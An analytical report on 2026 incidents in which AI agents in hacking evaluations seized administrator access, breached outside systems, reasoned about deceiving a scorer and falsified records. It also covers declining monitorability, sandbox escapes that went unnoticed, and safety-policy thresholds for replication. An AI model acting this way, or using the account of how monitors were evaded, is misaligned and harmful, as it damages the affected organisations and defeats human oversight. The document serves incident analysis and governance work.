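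On 27 June, a security tool flagged unusual activity in the research environment. The responders correctly traced it to the ExploitGym test and found that agents were using an internal service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, after the agents' activity had caused that service to fail, another alert led responders to discover that agents had taken administrator control of it. They took the service offline, cancelled the agents' login details and repaired the weaknesses they knew about. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

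The alert of 27 June is the most telling of these because it came two weeks before the breach and the responders identified both the activity and its source. More monitoring would not have helped if they had made the same decision about what they found. OpenAI accepts that some of the early signals should have led to an earlier response.

OpenAI already had monitors that read models' reasoning, but it did not run them on the evaluations in this incident. It used them on many of its most advanced training runs and on most of its internal coding agents.

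The alert that finally led to a full investigation came on 19 July, at 12:03 UTC. According to OpenAI's published timeline, agents continued to gain access that afternoon, and one created an administrator account almost five hours after the alert. Early on 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created. They reported the whole family of research models shut down by 23 July, but later found another version still running and shut it down on 29 July. OpenAI describes that version as having little traffic and doesn't suggest that anything was hiding it. The company still needed ten days after the 19 July alert to find and stop every version on its own machines. METR's finding that agents couldn't keep a rogue deployment going against a determined company rests on the assumption that the company knows where to look.

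Anthropic took longer to discover its incidents, and no alert flagged them. The earliest date from April and went unnoticed for roughly 12 to 16 weeks, until Anthropic began reviewing old records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. It stopped all its hacking tests on the first day of the review, identified all three incidents on the second, and notified Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July.

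Anthropic says that watching the test logs in real time and checking every route to the internet before the tests began would each have helped reveal the problem sooner. It also says that both companies could have reviewed the records more thoroughly. Responsibility was unclear because the open connection came from a misunderstanding between the companies. Anthropic says it is approaching the repairs as if it alone were responsible.

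AISI noticed its incident fastest, within about three days, through its general security monitoring. The team running the test began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes of the alert, and AISI contained the incident within an hour. AISI does not consider this a monitoring success, because real-time monitoring of the test could have flagged or blocked the behaviour earlier. It is now checking past evaluations for similar behaviour that it missed.

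| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in coverage | Reasoning monitors were not running on these evaluations | No real-time monitoring of the test logs | No monitor designed to watch the test as it ran |
| Earlier warning | Late May, 27 June and 5 July | None reported | None reported |
| What led to the full investigation | Security alert on 19 July | Review of old records from 23 July | Security alert on 28 July |
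| Delay before that | About eight weeks from the sign in late May; eight days from the Hugging Face breach | About 12 to 16 weeks for the earliest incident | Up to three days |
| Time to stop the activity | Began stopping the tests the same day; last version of the model shut down on 29 July | The runs had already ended; all hacking tests stopped on the first day of the review | About an hour |
| Problem with responsibility | Information about the message board didn't reach the leaders handling security alerts | Misunderstanding with an outside company | Had not revisited an earlier judgement that the risk was acceptable |
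| Fix reported | Wider monitoring, deadlines for responding, clearer authority to stop a run | Wider continuous monitoring, better tools for investigating, stricter checks on suppliers | Real-time monitoring and tighter internet controls, in place by October |

Ranking the three organisations by these delays would be unfair. AISI had 122 runs to look through, while Anthropic searched 141,006 and OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and some incidents were harder to spot than others. But none of the full investigations began with a monitor built to watch AI agents. Two began with ordinary security tools, and the third with a search Anthropic started because of someone else's incident.

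### OpenAI's new rules

OpenAI has made the most detailed changes to its monitoring. It now requires monitoring of models' reasoning during tests and during training runs with tools. For its more capable Astra models, the requirement covers every use with tools. The company aims to cover all work in which a model has access to tools.

The most serious alerts, such as one about a model crossing a critical security boundary, page someone at any hour. Responders may end the experiment, and are expected to pause it unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI is working on a way to end a test automatically if nobody answers the page, and eventually wants severe cases to trigger a shutdown without human involvement.

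Under this rule, the people who want to continue must justify doing so. On 27 June the responders knew the activity was real but decided it didn't justify stopping the test. If a similar alert now counted as one of the most serious, the same finding would require them to pause. The rule's effect therefore depends largely on how OpenAI grades alerts. In August it was still developing a framework for which behaviour staff must escalate and how they should respond at each level. It was also specifying which teams must take part and who can pause a run, isolate a system or approve a restart.

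OpenAI's notification and response can each take up to 30 minutes, which gives agents up to an hour to keep acting. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* cites a forensic analysis by Hugging Face, which counted roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, or about 290 an hour on average. At that rate, agents could take about 290 more actions in the hour. Those actions could do serious damage, but they would amount to less than 2% of the number taken in the Hugging Face incident.

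OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have given more than a day's warning before the Hugging Face breach, which is plenty of time for a rule that works in half-hours. If the estimate is right, the new system would probably have prevented the breach, provided that staff paused the agents.

However, testing a monitor on past events can make it look better than it is. OpenAI had already used the incident to improve its monitor's recall (the share of relevant cases it finds), so a fair test would need incidents that nobody had used to improve the monitor.

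The records were also unusually easy to interpret because, according to OpenAI, the agents were highly explicit in their reasoning about trying to deceive the scorer. A monitor that reads reasoning should do well with such agents, so the result is little evidence of how it would do with agents that wrote down less.

Testing a monitor on a known incident also doesn't measure its false alarm rate. Suppose a company launches 20,000 agents and its monitor wrongly flags one in every 1,000 to staff. They would have 20 false alarms to review, or up to ten hours of work at half an hour each. At one in 100, they would have 200 false alarms and up to 100 hours of work, and would have to pause a lot of legitimate research or start dismissing alerts quickly. OpenAI gives no false alarm rate in its account of the incident, so outsiders can't tell how practical the 30-minute rule is.

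Nobody outside OpenAI has published a check of these claims. OpenAI hired the security firm CrowdStrike to help validate its main findings about the incident. METR and Redwood Research's investigation did not cover OpenAI's own investigation or its planned fixes.

### Models are becoming harder to monitor

OpenAI's reforms depend heavily on reading what models write as they reason, which is becoming less reliable. In December 2026, AISI published results from its pre-release tests of models. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) concludes that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

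Models are getting better at solving hard problems without writing out their reasoning, and a monitor that reads reasoning can't help much if the model doesn't need to write any. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, reports that GPT-6 Astra could solve maths problems without written reasoning that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. No model AISI had tested earlier got beyond problems that would take about six minutes.

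This weakens one of the more reassuring findings in METR's assessment of four companies, that in early 2026 the best models couldn't carry out long chains of reasoning without writing them down. But 40 minutes of competition maths is far less than the days of planning a large unauthorised operation might take, and skill at maths may not carry over to that kind of planning.

AISI also found that when researchers told recent models to leave particular content out of their reasoning, they succeeded more often than earlier models did, though they still had difficulty doing so over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures on how often models do this in ordinary use.

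In another experiment, AISI asked models to try to get out of simulated sandboxes while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 without its safeguards got out unnoticed in 45% of the attempts it made. The figure for earlier models was below 15%. However, Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of its runs, and the 45% leaves these out. Counting all runs, it escaped unnoticed about 16% of the time:

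(1 − 0.64) × 0.45 ≈ 0.16

The 45% figure is the better measure of capability. The monitor also caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions, so stronger barriers still helped. According to 凤凰网科技, AISI considers monitoring useful but sees no sign that the decline will reverse on its own.

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) explains that developers typically use one advanced AI model to monitor another, alongside ordinary security and network monitoring. If one of these gets worse, much more misbehaviour could go unnoticed. As an invented example, suppose that a monitor reading a model's reasoning catches 90% of serious misbehaviour, that network monitoring catches 60%, and that they miss things independently of each other. Together they miss 4%. If the first monitor's rate fell to 50%, they would miss 20%, five times as much.

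OpenAI expects the decline to continue. Its paper *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines how well models perform without written reasoning and how well they can control their reasoning when they do write it down. Models that were better at predicting text after their initial training also reasoned better without writing anything down, as did models with some changes to their design. Reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for good results, could make models better at controlling their written reasoning, as could training on text from other models. The researchers call both measurements imperfect stand-ins for monitorability, but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

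If that is right, developers can't avoid the problem just by dropping one bad training practice, because some of its causes also make models more useful. It is also awkward for OpenAI, which calls monitorability a core pillar of its arguments that its models are safe and responded to the July incident by relying more on written reasoning. That was probably still the right choice for the models of 2026, since OpenAI says this method would have caught the agents in time. But the company will need other methods in place before this one stops working.

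### Internal testing and public use

Most of this evidence concerns internal testing, in which an organisation deliberately turned some safeguards off. Anthropic says the safeguards on its publicly available models would have blocked the behaviour in its three incidents. OpenAI makes a similar claim about its products. It checked some of the incident's records with a system it offers customers, in which a second model reviews risky actions before they happen, and found that the system would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record. AISI says there is no clear indication of similar activity outside testing.

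These claims are plausible, since a company has good reason to protect its customers better than its experiments. But Anthropic and OpenAI are assessing their own products, and OpenAI's result comes from preliminary experiments on records of an incident it already understood. AISI's statement is also limited by how well anyone can observe models in public use. When an agent works inside a customer's systems, the developer, the customer and every outside service it contacts each hold only part of the record, so activity that looks suspicious as a whole may look ordinary to each of them.

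Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released to the public in September, performed better than its predecessors but was also better at avoiding monitoring. Axios raises the possibility that models are becoming safer and harder to monitor at the same time. If so, a fall in the number of incidents that companies detect could mean either that models misbehave less or that monitors miss more. OpenAI's rule that monitors must cover every use of Astra-class models with tools would help, but the company lists it among its requirements for research work, so it's unclear whether it extends to customers.

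### Investigating and reporting incidents

METR thinks companies should learn more from the incidents they do detect. About a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, METR called on companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, with independent researchers either leading the work or reviewing it closely. METR's Frontier Risk Report had already documented 44 cases in which agents knowingly acted against their users' intentions.

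According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to establish what happened and why. They would first examine which models took part, which safeguards were active, how the agents' reasoning changed over time, whether the agents tried to deceive people or worked together, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. To explain the causes, they would ask whether particular training runs had rewarded the behaviour, whether it had appeared suddenly, and whether the developer's planned fixes would address its cause.

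A full investigation of this kind could take weeks or months, so METR suggests publishing narrower findings first. Investigators would also need enough access to run the models themselves, try to reproduce the behaviour, read complete records, interview staff and search the training data for similar cases. Ideally, they would also retrain models without some of that data to see whether the behaviour disappeared. Retraining would give the most direct evidence about causes, but it would be expensive for large models, and a company might not want outsiders to see how it trains them.

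METR and Redwood Research's work at OpenAI met only part of this standard, because the team could not question the research model or investigate its training. Records that agents can reach may also be unreliable, and METR found falsified ones in this case. In July, Anthropic and METR were discussing terms that would go further in one respect, by letting METR run the models involved as well as read all the transcripts.

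An internal log would help a company spot patterns in its own incidents, but it wouldn't warn anyone else. The events of July are a good argument for also telling others. Anthropic had held the records of its three April incidents for months, and it found all three within three days of OpenAI's announcement, which gave it a reason to look. If OpenAI had kept its incident private, the affected companies might still not know that anyone had broken into their systems. If OpenAI had also understood and shared the signs its staff saw in May at the time, other developers could have checked, before any of the July incidents, whether their own agents were reaching the internet.

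Disclosure also hurts the company that makes it. OpenAI's announcement brought it weeks of bad publicity, which a competitor with similar incidents could have avoided by not searching its records. Under a voluntary system, the companies that search most thoroughly appear to have the most problems. Mandatory reporting would remove some of that disadvantage, but it would only cover incidents that companies detect, so the rules would also need to require some monitoring. They would also have to cover models that companies use only internally, since the attack on Hugging Face came mostly from one of those.

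## How companies and governments set thresholds

A threshold should make a company act when tests suggest that a model could cause serious harm, before it does. Anthropic published the first policy with such thresholds in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within eight months. All three companies' early policies named some ability to replicate that would require a response, but none of their latest published policies has a threshold for replication itself.

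### From a test result to a decision

CSIS describes a threshold as the point at which a particular harm becomes feasible for a particular actor. A company also needs a test of how close a model is to that point, and a response chosen in advance. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) includes all three. It defines a "critical capability level" as the minimum abilities a model would need to cause severe harm by some route. The company runs "early warning evaluations" and sets an alert threshold that a model should reach before the critical level. When a model reaches the alert threshold, staff assess it more closely and write a response plan, which usually involves tighter security for the model's weights and more safeguards on its use.

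The alert has to come early because companies test only at intervals. If a model's ability doubles at a steady rate, then

alert level = critical level × 2^(−time between tests / doubling time)

Suppose the danger begins when a model can do 20-hour tasks. Liu and colleagues cite METR's estimate that the length of tasks agents can complete has doubled about every seven months. At that rate, a company that tests every three months should set its alert at about 15 hours, and one that tests every six months at about 11. If the doubling time fell to four months, the company testing every six months would need an alert at about 7 hours. Anthropic moved from three months to six in October 2024. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the shorter interval had forced teams to prioritize frequent testing over thorough testing. Testing less often to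 test more thoroughly is reasonable, but it requires a wider margin between the alert and the point where the danger begins.

Tests rarely settle whether a model has reached a threshold. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains that some evaluations can help rule this out, but that a model can pass them without having reached the threshold. OpenAI therefore also needs a rule for doubtful cases, and it has sometimes treated a threshold as crossed because it could not rule this out. In February, Anthropic (2026) judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the company's threshold for automating AI research, but reported that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder and that the assessments were "more subjective than we would like".

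The people making these judgements work for the company that wants to use or sell the model. The outside review *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the latest version of the framework an improvement but criticises its reliance on internal judgement with limited external accountability. CSIS wants government agencies that buy frontier systems to require repeated evaluations, and a new assessment whenever a model's performance changes materially.

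### How the replication thresholds disappeared

Under Anthropic's first policy, a model that showed precursors of autonomous replication would need stricter safeguards, called ASL-3. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a post on LessWrong, describes an early test for this, the "autonomy yellow line". It consisted of five tasks that would each take a human expert two to eight hours. A model crossed the line if it passed at least half of them, and one success in ten attempts counted as a pass. If "at least half" means three tasks, a model with a 10% chance of success on each attempt would cross the line about 77% of the time. Crossing the line is therefore suitable as a warning, but it is very weak evidence that a model could replicate. According to the post, it was also hard to tell how the five tasks related to the threshold they were supposed to warn about.

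In October 2024 Anthropic turned the threshold into a "checkpoint". Reaching it would lead to more testing and faster preparation of safeguards, but would no longer automatically require them. Anthropic said it had originally wanted some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats, and now thought replication abilities at that level did not call for ASL-3. *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, another LessWrong post, called the downgrade unsettling and complained that practically nothing in the new policy was fixed in advance. The changelog includes a reason for the change, but not what Anthropic had learned that changed its mind.

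Version 3.4, in force since July 2026, has four thresholds and no checkpoint for replication. Two thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons, and one concerns automated research. The fourth, "misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings", is the closest to a replication threshold, but a system could meet it without being able to copy itself. It covers systems that have extensive access to sensitive assets and enough autonomy and subterfuge to plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe more likely.

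Anthropic has also weakened the link between a threshold and a response. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), it publicly committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. In the 2026 policy, Anthropic separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says it can't commit to following those recommendations unilaterally. For misaligned systems, it mainly plans to report regularly on their abilities and tendencies, how they are monitored, and the risk they pose.

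Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a paper from the AI governance research group GovAI, argues that honesty about such constraints is better than keeping commitments the company would not follow in practice. But it warns that other companies could use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

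Google DeepMind once had the clearest replication threshold of the three. In its *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024), a model reached "Autonomy level 1" if it could acquire resources by itself and use them to run and sustain more copies of itself on rented hardware. If a model reached the warning level before suitable safeguards were ready, the company would pause further development or deployment, or add other protections such as more precise tests.

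Google DeepMind removed the threshold after less than nine months. A footnote in its *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025) gives two reasons: a new section on misalignment covered most of the advanced risk, and the remaining risk, from people misusing such a model, needed only fairly basic security and no extra restrictions on use.

Google DeepMind's replacement threshold is whether a model has enough stealth and awareness of its situation that, without further safeguards, the company can't rule out the model significantly undermining human control. A model that could earn money and rent servers, but made no effort to hide, would have crossed the 2024 threshold but might not cross this one. The current framework does say that security for the weights also protects against self-exfiltration.

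OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, put replication under "model autonomy". A model that could survive and replicate in the wild with minimal human direction would have reached the category's highest level. OpenAI dropped that category in 2025. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* lists autonomous replication and adaptation as a "Research Category", an area that could pose severe risks but doesn't yet meet the criteria for tracking. OpenAI said it was still developing threat models and tests for its Research Categories.

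The outside commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* welcomed the research categories. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, thezvi was more critical. He thinks it is a mistake to defend only against dangers that someone can describe in detail, especially for autonomous replication. His objection has some merit, because an agent that can adapt is dangerous partly in ways that nobody can list beforehand. But a company also can't choose a sensible safeguard without some idea of what it is guarding against.

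| | First policy | Changes in 2024 and 2025 | Latest published version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Precursors of replication required stricter safeguards | A checkpoint that prompted more testing | No threshold or checkpoint; the closest threshold concerns sabotage |
| Google DeepMind | A threshold of its own | Removed; new levels for stealth and awareness of the situation | One such level, in a tier for significant but less than severe risks |
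| OpenAI | Part of the top level of "model autonomy" | A subject of research | Still a subject of research; a separate framework mentions acquiring resources |

### Official codes and red lines

OpenAI wrote the separate framework in its row to meet California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act. The framework also serves as a public summary of how the company follows the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Signing the code is voluntary and is one way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code, too, treats self-replication as part of a wider category. It requires signatories to assess four risks, including loss of control, and names self-replication as one way that loss of control could arise.

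The code leaves each company to define its own risk tiers. OpenAI has three for loss of control, and calls them exploratory except where they concern AI that improves itself. The top tier describes a model that outperforms the best human experts at most complex projects, and its examples include acquiring resources and expanding "against active countermeasures". A model could spread long before it fitted that description, since a fairly small open-weight model could already replicate under the easy conditions of Palisade's experiment.

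METR's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025) is a sample policy for an imaginary developer. It draws mainly on the code's safety chapter and shows the steps such a policy should contain, but a company can complete every step and still set its tiers too high.

Shanghai AI Laboratory, by contrast, treats self-replication as a risk of its own. Its 2025 report on frontier risks uses yellow lines as early warnings and red lines to mark intolerable risks. A model that crosses a yellow line needs stronger safeguards and a more controlled release, while crossing a red line should lead developers to suspend work on the model or its release. For self-replication, the yellow line is a safety score of 0.4, which several Qwen models failed to reach. Anyone can check a model's score against this number, but the test behind it did not involve escape. The laboratory also can't make Alibaba, which develops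 Qwen, act on the result.

Some scientists want governments to set a red line for everyone. In March 2024 a group of Chinese and Western researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, signed a statement in Beijing that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself "without explicit human ...". The Global Call for AI Red Lines, presented during the UN General Assembly in September 2025, asked governments to agree on enforceable limits by the end of 2026 and gave self-replication as a possible example. Governments had not reached such an agreement by early December 2026.

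A ban on the ability to replicate would be much harder to apply than a ban on letting models replicate. Some open-weight models can already copy themselves under favourable conditions, and nobody can recall them. Governments could still forbid people from releasing a self-replicating agent, or require developers to test for the ability before they publish a model's weights.

### What companies held back in 2026

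OpenAI slowed its work after the attack on Hugging Face. It first stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access, then let individual projects resume as they met new security rules. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 26 August, while the company did smaller runs to gather evidence about the models' behaviour. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that a significant number of projects involving cybersecurity research or the then-upcoming model Astra also remained paused.

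The attack was only part of the reason. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), OpenAI said that new test results and expert assessments meant it could not rule out that Astra had critical hacking abilities. It then required its strictest security for all work on Astra. OpenAI acted on the test results and assessments without waiting for proof, but the threshold concerned hacking, not self-proliferation. It released Astra to the public in September.

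OpenAI's policy may have worked less well for the models in the July attack. According to AI safety experts cited in Fortune on 25 July, those models may have reached a level at which the policy required OpenAI to act (Nolan, 2026). If the experts are right, the attack revealed the danger before OpenAI's own process did. OpenAI has since said it will revise the Preparedness Framework to cover training as well as release, and to reflect the environments in which future models operate.

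On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. He said that no incident had prompted the delay. Smaller-scale research continued. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved.

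Since April, Anthropic's policy had allowed the company to pause whenever it thought this appropriate, even if no rule required it. The delay shows that a company can hold back without a threshold that requires it to. But a company's leaders can more easily shorten a pause that depends on their own judgement. Neither company had a replication threshold that could have triggered the pause.

### Replication as a warning and as a trigger

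Google DeepMind made a good case for a replication threshold in 2024, before it removed its own. An adaptable model could do harm in many ways, and if it could also pay for its own growth, a lack of resources would not limit the damage. Replication is also harder to undo than most dangers, and its central event, a working copy on a second machine, is easy to observe in a test.

These thresholds are hard to apply, partly because their wording is vague. Google DeepMind's 2024 threshold required a model to "sustain" its copies but did not say for how long or against how much opposition. Whether a model crosses the line in the Beijing statement depends on what counts as assistance. When Palisade's model copied itself to three more machines in turn, the researchers had prepared the vulnerable servers and given it one instruction. Someone could reasonably say that it had crossed the Beijing line,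 or that it had not come close. It clearly had not shown the ability as METR defines it, which includes earning money.

A company could avoid this by tying the threshold to a specific test, but the available tests are indirect. Passing one test of a necessary skill should raise the estimated risk only modestly. A company that halted work after every pass would therefore halt too often, but one that waited until a model completed the whole sequence under realistic conditions might get the warning too late.

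The safeguards that a threshold triggers also have to match the danger. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both dropped their thresholds partly because they thought the attached safeguards were unnecessary. That view was defensible for the models of the time, but it predates the sharp improvement that Palisade measured in models from 2025 and 2026. The companies' reasons may still hold, but they should show this with current evidence.

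Open-weight models are the most serious problem for any trigger based on company promises. A policy at Anthropic or OpenAI doesn't bind other developers, and OpenAI expects many outside models, including open ones, to match the abilities of its July agents soon. The spread of such models can also weaken a careful company's own policy. Google DeepMind's framework lets the company consider whether other public models have similar abilities and weaker safeguards, in which case releasing its own model adds little risk. Each company could reason this way in turn while the total risk grew. Anthropic's policy at least requires its board and an independent trust to approve a risk report that relies heavily on such an argument.

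These objections apply to stopping all work automatically after one test, but much less to using replication as a warning. Anthropic's 2024 checkpoint was sensible because reaching it would have prompted closer testing and given the company time to strengthen its security. A developer of open-weight models would need the same warning before publishing a model, because it could not act on the warning afterwards.
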